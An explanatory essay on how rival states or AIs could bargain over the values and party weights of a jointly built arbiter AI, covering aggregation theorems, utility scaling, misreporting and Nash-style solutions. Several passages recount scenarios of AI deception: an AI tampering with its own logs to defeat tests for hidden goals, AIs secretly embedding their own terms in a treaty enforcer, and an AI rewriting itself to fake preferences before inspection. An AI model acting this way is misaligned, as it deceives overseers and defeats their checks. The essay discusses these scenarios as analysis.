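# Bargaining over the values and party weights of a jointly built arbiter AI

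## What a jointly built arbiter AI is and what its builders must agree on

An arbiter AI is an AI system that rival parties build together and empower to enforce an agreement among them. The parties may be states, companies or, in some versions of the idea, AI systems. Nobody has built one. The idea is part of the literature on how powerful actors with different aims might avoid a race or a war over advanced AI, and much of its mathematics comes from bargaining theory, an older branch of economics.

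A jointly built arbiter AI is meant to help rivals who can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree to share the gains from advanced AI. Each has reason to doubt the other's word, because whichever country pulls ahead in five years could take everything, and no court could stop it. So they build a single system, write the deal into its goals, and give it enough control over weapons, factories or computer chips to carry the deal out. A human arbitrator depends on the losing side to comply with a ruling, whereas an arbiter AI would carry out the ruling itself. The two countries then have less need to trust each other's future intentions, but they have to trust the machine and agree on its goals while they are still rivals.

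### Where the idea comes from

In one line of discussion on online forums about AI risk, the builders are themselves AIs. Two AIs with different goals could stop competing and merge by negotiating a compromise and jointly building a successor that pursues it. Some contributors expected this to be easier for AIs than for humans, for whom the nearest equivalent is perhaps raising children together. Others objected that an AI may have no explicit list of goals to average, because its goals may be encoded in a neural network (the kind of program behind today's AI systems) in a form that nobody can write down. One reply was that the AIs would only need to isolate the part of each network that scores outcomes, and the successor could then pursue a weighted average of the two scores. To settle the weights, though, they would probably have to look inside each other's networks, presumably because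 a party could otherwise exaggerate what it cares about.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations, "allies or adversaries", that must decide whether to cooperate in deploying one extremely powerful AI. He also gives the everyday example of a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting orders. He points out that the question of whose values the joint system ought to serve is moot unless both sides prefer the joint system to going alone. If the talks fail or become too complicated, each side gets its own system, and between nations that could mean an arms race that leaves everyone less time to check that the systems are safe. Critch therefore wants to make it easier to reach an agreement. His main theorem concerns parties with different beliefs, and it implies that each party's priority should change as evidence comes in.

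Two fictional scenarios address enforcement. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, American diplomats sketch an "AI arms control" treaty and wonder how anyone could monitor and enforce it, while most officials would rather extend their country's lead. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from early 2026, three rival AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty among states and, secretly, a division of outer space among the three rivals. These scenarios help show in detail what an arbiter might look like, but they are not evidence that one would work.

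### What the builders have to settle

The builders need to choose the form of the arbiter's objective. They could blend their values, so that the arbiter takes whichever action scores best on a mixture of what the parties want. They could instead write rules, such as a ban on training AIs above a certain size or attacking a neighbour, and allow everything else. Or they could divide up resources and have the arbiter guard the boundaries, with each party doing as it likes with its own share. The choice affects how much the arbiter has to know. An arbiter that guards boundaries just needs to know where they are, while one with a blended objective needs a good understanding of everyone's preferences to find trades that give each party more of what it cares about most.

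The builders must also agree on the size of each party's share. In a blended objective, the share is a party weight, the factor by which the arbiter multiplies that party's utility before adding the utilities together. In a division of resources, it is a percentage of land, energy or computing power. Under a set of rules, no single number gives a party's share, which depends on what the rules forbid each party to do and on who may vote on exceptions. In the 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, for example, the United States offers its closest allies seats on the committee that oversees its AI development, but the allies vote only on a specified set of high-stakes decisions, and American members alone decide most day-to-day matters.

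The hardest point to agree on may be whether anyone can later change the arbiter's objective or the parties' weights. Suppose A has twice B's computing power when they build the arbiter, and they set A's weight at two thirds. Ten years later, B has overtaken A. If these founding weights are permanent, the arbiter goes on favouring A and has the power to enforce this. This would be a case of lock-in, where some feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time. But if B can reopen the deal whenever it has grown stronger, A gains very little from it, since the arbiter was meant to hold the deal together even when one party became strong enough to break it.

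So the parties will care about whether there is a revision clause. A party that expects to decline wants permanent terms, while one that expects to grow wants the right to renegotiate. B might even accept a smaller weight today in exchange for that right, so it makes sense for the builders to negotiate the weights and the revision clause together.

### A running example

Suppose two parties, A and B, are considering an arbiter that could follow any of three policies. A likes policy X best, B likes Y best, and Z is a compromise. If they don't reach a deal, they get whatever outcome would occur without an arbiter.

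| | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 100 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 0 | 100 |
| Policy Z | 70 | 60 |
| No deal | 40 | 20 |

Each column is part of a utility function, which represents how strongly a party prefers some outcomes to others. The numbers are defined by the party's preferences over gambles. A's 70 for Z means that A is equally content with Z for certain and with a lottery that has a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Y. B's 60 means that B is equally content with Z for certain and with a lottery that has a 60% chance of Y and a 40% chance of X.

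The two columns have no common unit, so the table doesn't show that A enjoys Z more than B does. If B multiplied all of its numbers by ten, they would describe the same preferences.

Party weights affect which option the arbiter chooses, so parties that disagree about weights are disagreeing about what the arbiter will do. With a weight of one half for each party, Z scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65, while X and Y score 50 each, so the arbiter chooses Z. With 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, X scores 80, Z scores 68 and Y scores 20, so the arbiter chooses X. The choice also depends on the units each party uses. If B had written its utilities on a scale from 0 to 1,000, weights of one half each would have led the arbiter to choose Y, with a score of 500 against 335 for Z. Equal weights therefore do not guarantee equal treatment unless the parties have agreed on how to measure their utilities.

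The arbiter may also use lotteries. In Critch's model, the machine picks one policy at random at the outset and follows it for good. A party's utility from a lottery is the average of its utilities from the policies, weighted by the policies' probabilities. A fair coin toss between X and Y thus gives each party 50, which is less than each would get under Z.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The coin toss is not Pareto-optimal, but Z is, and so are some other lotteries. For example, a one-third chance of X and a two-thirds chance of Z gives A 80 and B 40, and no other policy or lottery would give one party more without giving the other less.

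The set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes is the Pareto frontier. On a graph with A's utility along the bottom and B's up the side, the frontier here is two straight lines, one from Y to Z and one from Z to X. Moving from Y towards Z, B loses 4 points for every 7 that A gains. Beyond Z, the rate is much worse, with B losing 2 points for every 1 that A gains. This change in the rate is why a compromise like Z is attractive under a fairly wide range of weights.

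The disagreement point is what each party gets if they strike no bargain, here 40 for A and 20 for B. It could represent a world in which both have built their own AIs and A is likelier to come out ahead. B will refuse a deal that simply installs X, because B would get 0 instead of 20, and A will refuse Y for a similar reason. This rules out both ends of the frontier. The remaining deals range from a lottery between Y and Z that gives A 40 and B about 77, to a lottery between Z and X that gives A 90 and B 20. Compared with no deal, A gains nothing from the first lottery and B gains nothing from the second.

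Every outcome on that stretch is Pareto-optimal, and neither party would do better by walking away from it. Pareto-optimality gives no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to another, so something else has to determine which one the parties agree on.

### The technical precondition

All of this assumes that developers can reliably give an AI a chosen objective. Critch explicitly assumes that an adequate method will eventually exist for aligning a machine with a single decision-maker, and begins his analysis there. Without such a method, writing a weight of 0.6 into the parties' contract would not reliably affect what the machine does.

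In late 2026 the precondition is far from being met to the standard that a powerful and perhaps permanent enforcer would need. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the alignment of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as an unsolved technical problem. In September the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cited recent incidents with rogue AI systems as a reason for the US and Chinese governments to discuss the loss of human control over the most advanced models.

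An arbiter's builders would have to rule out the failure described in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a company writes down the goals and principles it intends for its AI in a document called the Spec. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow domain it can't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest. The resulting AI has its own goals and treats the Spec as an annoying constraint. The stakes would be high if an arbiter treated a treaty between two nuclear powers the same way.

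Rivals also need to be able to check the result. Each has to satisfy itself that the other's engineers haven't slipped in a hidden preference for their own side. Critch's model avoids this problem by assuming that both parties have common knowledge of the machine's policy. In a scenario imagined by the AI Futures Project, officials set two advanced AIs to test each other for hidden goals, but the misaligned one has already tampered with its own logs, and the human scientists get ambiguous results. Both AIs in that scenario come from the same country. An arbiter's builders would also each suspect the other of rigging the tests.

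### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China are the obvious candidates to build an arbiter. They began to talk about AI again in 2026, but they are not discussing anything like an arbiter.

In May Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, urged the two governments to limit it to exchanging technical practice, without bargaining or aiming for a binding treaty. Even the more ambitious proposals they reject fall well short of a jointly built enforcer. A former official wanted some constraints on each country's AI development, and an industry analyst wanted red lines around matters such as cyber operations that use AI. MacCarthy and Schonander's model for what the talks might produce is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the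 decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side's restraint in that case depended on the other's, whereas an arbiter is for cases where each side will hold back only if something makes the other hold back too.

A US-China summit in Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), although American officials had announced plans for a channel through which the two governments could alert each other to AI incidents. The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date of the next round (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The agenda reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* included avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced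 models, keeping human judgment in control, and the incident channel, but not a jointly built system.

The US and China came closest to a substantive deal when their presidents met in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist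 regulation" of AI.

If the Shenzhen understanding lasts, it may be an obstacle to an arbiter, because the two presidents say they don't want a system that could use military force against a violator without asking a human. An arbiter that controlled chips and data centres but not weapons would be more compatible with the understanding, though it would have less to threaten a violator with.

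## Adding the parties' preferences together with fixed weights

The simplest way to blend the parties' values is to fix the party weights once and have the arbiter maximise the weighted sum of utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that the arbiter's objective must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities if the parties and the arbiter all follow the standard theory of rational choice and the arbiter never overrides the parties where they agree.

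### The aggregation theorem

The theorem assumes that each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the arbiter does so too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto condition. When every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the arbiter must be indifferent as well, and when at least one party prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the arbiter must prefer the first. Under these assumptions the arbiter's utility function U has the form

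U = c + w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

where u_A and u_B are the parties' utilities, the weights w_A and w_B are both positive, and c is a constant that affects no choice. With more parties, the sum has more terms.

To see why, we can plot every lottery on the graph from the running example, with A's expected utility along the bottom and B's up the side. If two lotteries land on the same point, both parties are indifferent between them, so the arbiter must be too. The arbiter's score for a lottery therefore depends only on its position on the graph.

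When a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each party's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities from the two lotteries, so the toss is at the midpoint of the line joining them on the graph. For example, a toss between X, at (100, 0), and Z, at (70, 60), is at (85, 30). The arbiter also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so its score for the toss must be halfway between its scores for X and Z. The same reasoning works for any two lotteries and any odds, so the score changes at a constant rate along every straight line on the graph. The score must therefore form a tilted plane, which means it equals a constant plus one number times A's utility plus another number times B's. These two numbers are the weights. They must be positive because a move that helps one party without hurting the other has to raise the score.

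The last step requires options varied enough that one party's utility can change while the other's stays the same. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states this as a separate condition of the theorem.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact form of most of its assumptions. Broome (1990) proved it in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* using a different version of expected utility theory from the one economists usually use. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion holds approximately when the assumptions nearly hold. This is useful for an arbiter because engineers are unlikely to satisfy the Pareto condition exactly. The assumption that the parties share the same probabilities matters more. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights are generally incompatible with Pareto-optimality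 when the parties have different beliefs.

Critch and Russell also prove a result that assumes nothing about the arbiter's own preferences. If the arbiter may choose among policies at random at the start, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with no negative weights. Strictly, the "if" half needs both weights to be above zero, because an arbiter that gave B no weight could leave B worse off than necessary and still maximise the sum. So for any Pareto-optimal deal, however the parties reached it, someone could afterwards find weights that fit, even if those weights played no part in the bargaining.

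Neither result determines which weights the parties should choose. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi established the weighted sum but did not identify the weights. Weights of 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B satisfy his assumptions as well as equal weights do.

### How the weights change the outcome

In the running example, A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w. X scores 100w, Y scores 100(1 − w), and Z scores 70w + 60(1 − w), or 60 + 10w. Z beats Y when w is above 4/11 (about 0.36) and beats X when w is below 2/3.

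| A's weight | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Arbiter picks | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 36 | 64 | 63.6 | Y | 0 | 100 |
| 0.37 | 37 | 63 | 63.7 | Z | 70 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 65 | Z | 70 | 60 |
| 0.66 | 66 | 34 | 66.6 | Z | 70 | 60 |
| 0.67 | 67 | 33 | 66.7 | X | 100 | 0 |

The arbiter does the same thing for any weight on A between 0.37 and 0.66, so negotiating within that range changes nothing. Raising A's weight to 0.67 takes B from 60 to 0, which is worse for B than no deal.

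The jumps are this big because the arbiter has only three policies to choose from. Suppose instead that it divides a stock of resources, and that each party's utility is proportional to the square root of its share, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. Small changes in weight then produce small changes in the division. Equal weights give an equal split, a weight of 0.6 gives A about 69% of the resources, and a weight of two thirds gives A 80%. But if each party's utility is proportional to its share, the arbiter gives everything to whichever party has more than half the weight. A weight of two thirds can therefore give a party 80% of the resources or all of them, so parties that settle on a weight before they know the shape of the frontier don't know what outcome they have agreed to.

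### Weights and units

As the running example showed, equal weights mean little until the parties agree on units. Multiplying B's numbers by any factor above 1.75, such as 2, switches the arbiter from Z to Y.

Changing a party's weight has the same effect on the sum as changing the unit of its utility function. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that the weights can therefore be absorbed into the utility functions, which are then added unweighted. For example, if A and B have equal weights, doubling B's utilities has the same effect as keeping them unchanged and setting the weights to one third for A and two thirds for B.

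Sometimes there is a natural unit for comparing the parties' utilities, such as money. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of two people bargaining over a single item, which is worth $100 to one and $50 to the other. It seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, and a method that ignored the scale would not account for this difference. But if an arbiter measured utility in dollars, it would favour rich parties, who can offer more for a convenience than a poor party can for a necessity. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes a proposal by Fleurbaey and Zuber to adjust the units so that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. It's not obvious what the poverty line would be for a state or an AI system.

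### Scaling by range and by variance

When there is no natural unit, the parties can agree on a formula that produces one. Range scaling sets each party's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. Variance scaling rescales each party's utilities so that every party's have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the running example, both parties' utilities already run from 0 to 100, and their variances over X, Y and Z are almost equal. With equal weights, the arbiter picks Z under either formula.

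Peitler and Schlag derive range scaling from axioms. They begin with Harsanyi's theorem and add anonymity, meaning that swapping two people's preferences must not change the result, and limits on which information may count. If there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, the only rule that satisfies all the axioms is a plain sum of range-scaled utilities. In one version the range covers only the options available now, while in another it covers every option that could arise in the setting.

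The choice between these versions can reverse the result, as in an example that Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce. Four healthy kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child has a fatal illness and would die under x but be cured under y. If the range covers only x and y, x scores 1 and y scores 0 for each healthy child, the scores are reversed for the sick child, and x wins by four to one. If the range also covers imaginable options in which one of the healthy children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to x's score, and y wins.

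Anonymity is a problem for an arbiter because it forces the weights to be equal. A country with twice its rival's computing power may well refuse to accept equal weights as a starting point.

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that range scaling was especially fair, because other formulas are just as symmetrical, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and making their utilities for all the options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes Sen's objection and tentatively favours variance scaling. The paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory an "equal say". It defines "equal say" in two ways. Variance scaling follows from reasonable assumptions under both definitions, but range scaling follows under only one.

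*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about closely related work, finds that range scaling has better formal properties. One is that it ignores duplicate options, since they leave the best and worst options unchanged. Under variance scaling, if A's weight is 0.65 and somebody adds four copies of X that differ only in ink colour, the copies change both parties' variances and the arbiter switches from Z to X. This seems a serious objection to using variance scaling in an arbiter, because whoever drew up the list could change the outcome by splitting one policy into several.

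But range scaling is sensitive to options that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with noticing this in 1951. The running example could also include a policy W, such as an attack on A's cities, with a utility of −100 for A and 0 for B. Both parties prefer Z to W, so the arbiter should never pick W. But adding W doubles A's range, which halves the scaled differences between A's other options, and at equal weights the arbiter now picks Y instead of Z. Variance scaling also leads to Y here. A party with more to fear therefore loses influence over unrelated decisions.

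The arbiter could avoid some of this by recomputing the scale for each decision, using only the options available. *Statistical normalization methods* shows that any formula used this way can produce cycles, in which the arbiter chooses P over Q, Q over R, and R over P. The paper favors a single scale that covers all the decisions that might come up, with each decision weighted by its likelihood. The founders would also have to agree on those decisions and their likelihoods.

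### How false reports pay

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that scaling stops any party from outweighing the others by reporting enormous utilities. B can still lie about its relative preferences, for instance by claiming to dislike the compromise. Suppose that A's weight is 0.48, A reports honestly, and B knows A's numbers.

| Utility that B reports for Z | Choice under range scaling | Choice under variance scaling |
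|---|---|---|
| 60 (the truth) | Z | Z |
| 35 | Y | Y |
| 0 | Y | X |

B gets its favourite policy under either formula by reporting 35. Under range scaling, reporting 0 also works, and A can do nothing about it, because even if A reported Z as its joint favourite, Z would score only 48 against 52 for Y. More generally, under range scaling any party with over half the weight can get its favourite policy by reporting that every other policy is worthless. If B did this, A would get 0, compared with 40 from no deal, so A would refuse to build the arbiter if it saw this coming.

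Under variance scaling, the same extreme lie backfires. It increases the spread of B's numbers, so the formula shrinks them all, and the arbiter picks X, the worst policy for B. The successful lie of 35 depends on knowing roughly what A wants. This fits a result, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison* attributes to Owen Cotton-Barratt, that variance scaling resists lying in certain circumstances when the liar doesn't know the others' utilities. Rival states with intelligence services may know too much about each other to benefit from this resistance.

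Range scaling also rewards a party for understating its fears. In the example with policy W, A could claim that an attack on its cities would be no worse for it than Y. Its range would go back to 100, and at equal weights the arbiter would return to Z. But the arbiter would then have a false record of how much A fears an attack, and might rely on it in a later emergency.

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, under every scaling method that leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes, a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences, unless the method makes one party a dictator. The parties would therefore need some way to check each other's reports. AI systems might inspect each other's code, but a participant in one online discussion replied that an AI could rewrite itself before the inspection so that it really had the preferences it claimed. Another participant suggested checking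 the records of how each AI was trained. A state has no code to inspect, so its rivals would have to infer its preferences from what it has paid for or fought for.

### Flat stretches of the frontier

Even with honest reports and agreed units, weights can't always pick out the deal the parties want. When A's weight w is 2/3, X and Z both score 66.7, and so does every lottery between them. Suppose A and B have agreed on a one-third chance of X and a two-thirds chance of Z, which gives A 80 and B 40. The arbiter picks Z if w is slightly below 2/3 and X if it is slightly above. At exactly 2/3, the agreed lottery ties with X, so the arbiter could pick X and leave B with nothing. The same problem arises at w = 4/11 for lotteries between Y and Z.

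One repair would be for the arbiter to maximise the weighted sum and break any tie for first place in B's favour. But this rule picks Z, and breaking ties in A's favour picks X. To get a result between the two, the rule would have to describe the agreed lottery, for example by requiring the arbiter to bring A as close as possible to 80, and the weights would then have very little effect on the choice. The rule also applies only to exact ties. If the arbiter revised its estimate of Z's value to A from 70 to 71, Z would win outright.

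A better fix is to draw the weights by lot when the parties build the arbiter. For example, A's weight could be 0.8 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. The arbiter chooses X under the first weight and Z under the second, so before the draw A expects 80 and B expects 40, as agreed. Both weights are far enough from 2/3 that small errors in the estimates don't change the arbiter's choice. Every point on a flat stretch of the frontier is a mixture of the points at its ends, so such draws can reach any deal on the running example's frontier. The parties then bargain over the odds of the draw as well as the weights.

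Before the draw, B expects 40 on average. If it loses, the arbiter will give it 0, which is less than the 20 it would have got by walking away beforehand. B then has a strong reason to break the deal, so the draw is only as good as the arbiter's ability to hold the loser to it. If the arbiter is permanent, B's loss is too, and this form of lock-in doesn't even reflect the balance of power.

### Merging two AIs with incompatible goals

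The need for a draw came up early in discussions of merging AIs, when Wei Dai raised it in 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. That July, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had suggested that two AIs could cooperate more efficiently by merging than by trading. Companies that merge no longer have to bargain with each other or enforce contracts, but they have to keep making sure that managers serve the owners. Two AIs that built a joint successor could avoid this continual oversight, since they would only have to check the successor once, during construction, before handing over everything they own.

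By September, Dai (2008) had found, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, that adding two AIs' utilities can prevent them from merging even when both have a reason to. In the example, one AI's goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and the other's is to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its preferred item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each, so they have a reason to merge. But if the new AI simply adds their utilities, it will put all its effort into whichever goal has the higher chance of success, even if the chances are 51% and 49%. An AI that knows its goal is the less likely one will therefore refuse to merge.

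Both AIs might accept a coin toss between the two goals, but an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its outcomes. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which is never higher than the larger of them. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an irrational one, and that the standard theory of rationality might not suit agents that act for groups.

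A later reply on another forum was that the AIs can hand over their power, watch a coin toss that they both trust, and then build an AI that maximises only the winner's utility. This successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that never has to value a lottery above its outcomes, because the toss happens before the successor is built. The coin needn't be fair. An AI that would win a war 30% of the time, and would otherwise get nothing, should accept any draw that gives it even a slightly better chance. The reply seems to answer the objection as long as the AIs can hand over their power before the toss. If the loser still controls its own factories and weapons, it could go to war.

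### Diamond's fairness objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used the same fact about averages to argue that Harsanyi's theorem ignores fairness. In *randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Segal presents the argument with one kidney and two patients. Each patient has a weight of 1, and a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving the kidney to either patient produces a total of 1. A coin toss gives each patient an expected utility of one half, which also adds up to 1. The weighted sum is therefore the same whether we toss a coin or hand the kidney to the first patient. Diamond thought this was wrong, because the toss gives both patients a chance.

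The weighted sum allows the arbiter to toss a coin when it is indifferent, so the arbiter could always do so when there is a tie, but this would only cover exact ties. If the first patient's utility from the kidney were 1.01, the weighted sum would require the arbiter to give it to him without a toss, and most people who care about equal chances would still want one.

Another reply includes fairness in the patients' own utilities. Losing a fair toss may be less bad than being passed over. If each patient rates losing the toss at 0.1 instead of 0, the toss gives each an expected 0.55, for a total of 1.1, so it now has the higher weighted sum. The theorem still holds, but the arbiter has to keep track of how each outcome came about. The parties also have something new to lie about, since B could exaggerate how much it resents being passed over.

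Someone who agrees with Diamond could instead drop the assumption that the arbiter ranks lotteries by expected utility. The second step of the proof then fails, and the objective no longer has to be a weighted sum. But if the arbiter strictly prefers a coin toss to giving the first patient the kidney, and the coin comes up for the first patient, it seems to have the same reason to toss again, and so on without end. To stop, it would have to treat the first toss as having given the second patient a fair chance.

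For an arbiter, the objection matters most when the parties want something they can't divide and there is no good compromise. In the running example, both parties prefer Z to a coin toss between X and Y, so neither has a reason to ask for the toss. If Z were unavailable, they would be in the same position as the two patients.

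## Bargaining solutions and the role of threats

Fixed weights determine how the arbiter chooses once it is running, but the parties still have to pick the weights. Bargaining theorists start with what each party would get without a deal, use that to pick a deal, and leave the parties to work out which weights would produce it.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who can help each other in more than one way, and gave trade between two nations as one example. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Their deal should then satisfy four conditions:

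- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- The deal doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of either party's utilities.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- If the parties strike some options off the list but keep the deal they would have chosen, they still choose it.

Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, the rule picks the one with the highest product of gains,

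(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where d_A and d_B are the parties' utilities at the disagreement point.

In the running example, the disagreement point is (40, 20). Policy Z gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 40, for a product of 1,200. Mixing in some X or Y lowers the product. For example, a 5% chance of X, with Z otherwise, gives gains of 31.5 and 37, for a product of about 1,166. So Nash's solution is Z, at (70, 60).

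The proof shows why a product appears. We can choose units so that the deal with the highest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. If another available deal had gains that added up to more than 2, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the highest product. All the options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. In this larger set, the first and third conditions leave (1, 1) as the only possible deal. Removing the extra options doesn't change the choice, by the fourth condition, and neither does going back to the original units.

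In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a ball, a pen and other small goods. The best trade by his formula gives Bill a utility gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Their utility scales are arbitrary, so comparing the two gains doesn't show who did better. If Bill and Jack could also pay each other, and each valued money in proportion to the amount, they would end up with the same profit in money.

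### Unequal bargaining power

A country that expects to dominate the talks may reject the symmetry condition. Without it, the other conditions allow a family of rules that maximise

(u_A − d_A)^p × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − p)

where p is A's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. Nash's solution is the case where p is one half. In the running example, any p from 0.3 to 0.6 still leads to Z. With p = 0.8, the deal is a lottery worth 80 to A and 40 to B.

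Bargaining power is different from party weight, though the two are easy to confuse. A party weight of 0.8 for A led the arbiter to choose X, which gives B nothing, whereas a bargaining power of 0.8 for A still leaves B with twice what it would get from no deal, because the bargaining formula counts only gains over the disagreement point and never leaves a party below it.

The formula doesn't specify where p comes from. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, complain that standard theory uses a party's strength to work out the disagreement point but not to split what remains. They describe two siblings who must divide an inheritance of €10. Going to court would waste €7 on lawyers, leaving €2 for the sibling with the better lawyer and €1 for the other. Nash's solution guarantees them these amounts and splits the remaining €7 equally, giving them €5.50 and €4.50.

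Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would also go to court over the €7 if they couldn't agree on it. The stronger one would again get twice as much as the weaker one, so he can insist on a further €2 for himself and €1 for the other. Repeating this until nothing remains in dispute gives €6.67 and €3.33. In simple cases like this one, the formula gives the same result with bargaining powers of two thirds and one third. If rival states reason this way, their relative strength affects both the minimum each will accept and how they divide the whole surplus.

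### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Nash's independence condition has an awkward consequence. Suppose both parties get 0 if they fail to agree, and they can choose between (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or any lottery over these. Nash's solution is (75, 75). Now engineers discover a new policy worth (100, 70). For any given payoff to A, the most B could get is at least as high as before, and usually higher. Yet Nash's solution is now the new policy, which lowers B's payoff from 75 to 70.

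Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence condition with one that rules this out. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain, which is the most it could gain while leaving the other no worse off than with no deal. After the engineers' discovery, each party would get about 77.

In the running example, A's best is 90 and B's is about 77, so their best possible gains are 50 and about 57. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party 64% of its best possible gain, at about (71.8, 56.4). The arbiter could deliver this through a lottery with a 6% chance of X and a 94% chance of Z.

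The drawback is that options nobody would choose can now affect the deal. If the parties struck Y off the list, Nash's solution would still be Z, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to about (75.7, 48.6), because B's best possible outcome would fall from 77 to 60. A would therefore have a reason to get Y ruled out before the talks began, perhaps on a pretext such as safety.

The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain. In the running example, each gains about 33.3, and the deal is about (73.3, 53.3). This rule satisfies the independence condition and avoids the problem with the engineers' discovery. But it violates the condition on units, so it makes sense only if the parties can compare their utilities.

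If B multiplied its numbers by ten, the egalitarian rule would count each of B's old points as ten, and B would end up with only about 25 on its old scale. B therefore gains by shrinking its numbers under the egalitarian rule, whereas it gained by inflating them under a weighted sum.

Mathematics alone doesn't settle which solution to use. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society could most easily sustain as a norm if people could break it at a cost. The answer can be Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or an equal split of the money, depending on what people are assumed to be able to do. The choice also matters for AI negotiators. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) warn in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that systems trained on different ideas of a fair deal may fail to reach an agreement.

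### From a solution to party weights

The parties can turn Nash's solution into party weights. On a smooth frontier, a small move away from the Nash deal that raises one party's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%. One point of utility is a larger percentage of a small gain than of a large one, so it has to count for more. The weights are therefore inversely proportional to the gains:

w_A : w_B = 1/(u_A − d_A) : 1/(u_B − d_B)

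If the parties have unequal bargaining powers, each party's side of the ratio is also multiplied by its power. In the running example, the gains of 30 and 40 imply a weight of 4/7 (about 0.57) for A and 3/7 for B. The arbiter chooses Z under these weights, and would also choose it under some other weights, because the frontier has a corner there.

This solves the problem of units. If B multiplies its numbers by ten, its gain becomes ten times as large, its weight relative to A's falls to a tenth of what it was, and the arbiter still picks Z. It also means a high weight doesn't show that a party got a good bargain, since A's weight is higher here partly because A gains fewer points.

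The other two solutions are harder to express as weights in this example because both lie on the flat stretch between Z and X. The parties would have to draw the weights by lot, as before. For the egalitarian deal, the lottery would need a one-in-nine chance of drawing a weight that leads to X.

The parties calculate the weights from the options they know about at the founding. An arbiter with fixed weights would keep using them even after new options changed which deal Nash's formula would pick.

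### Odds of victory as a disagreement point

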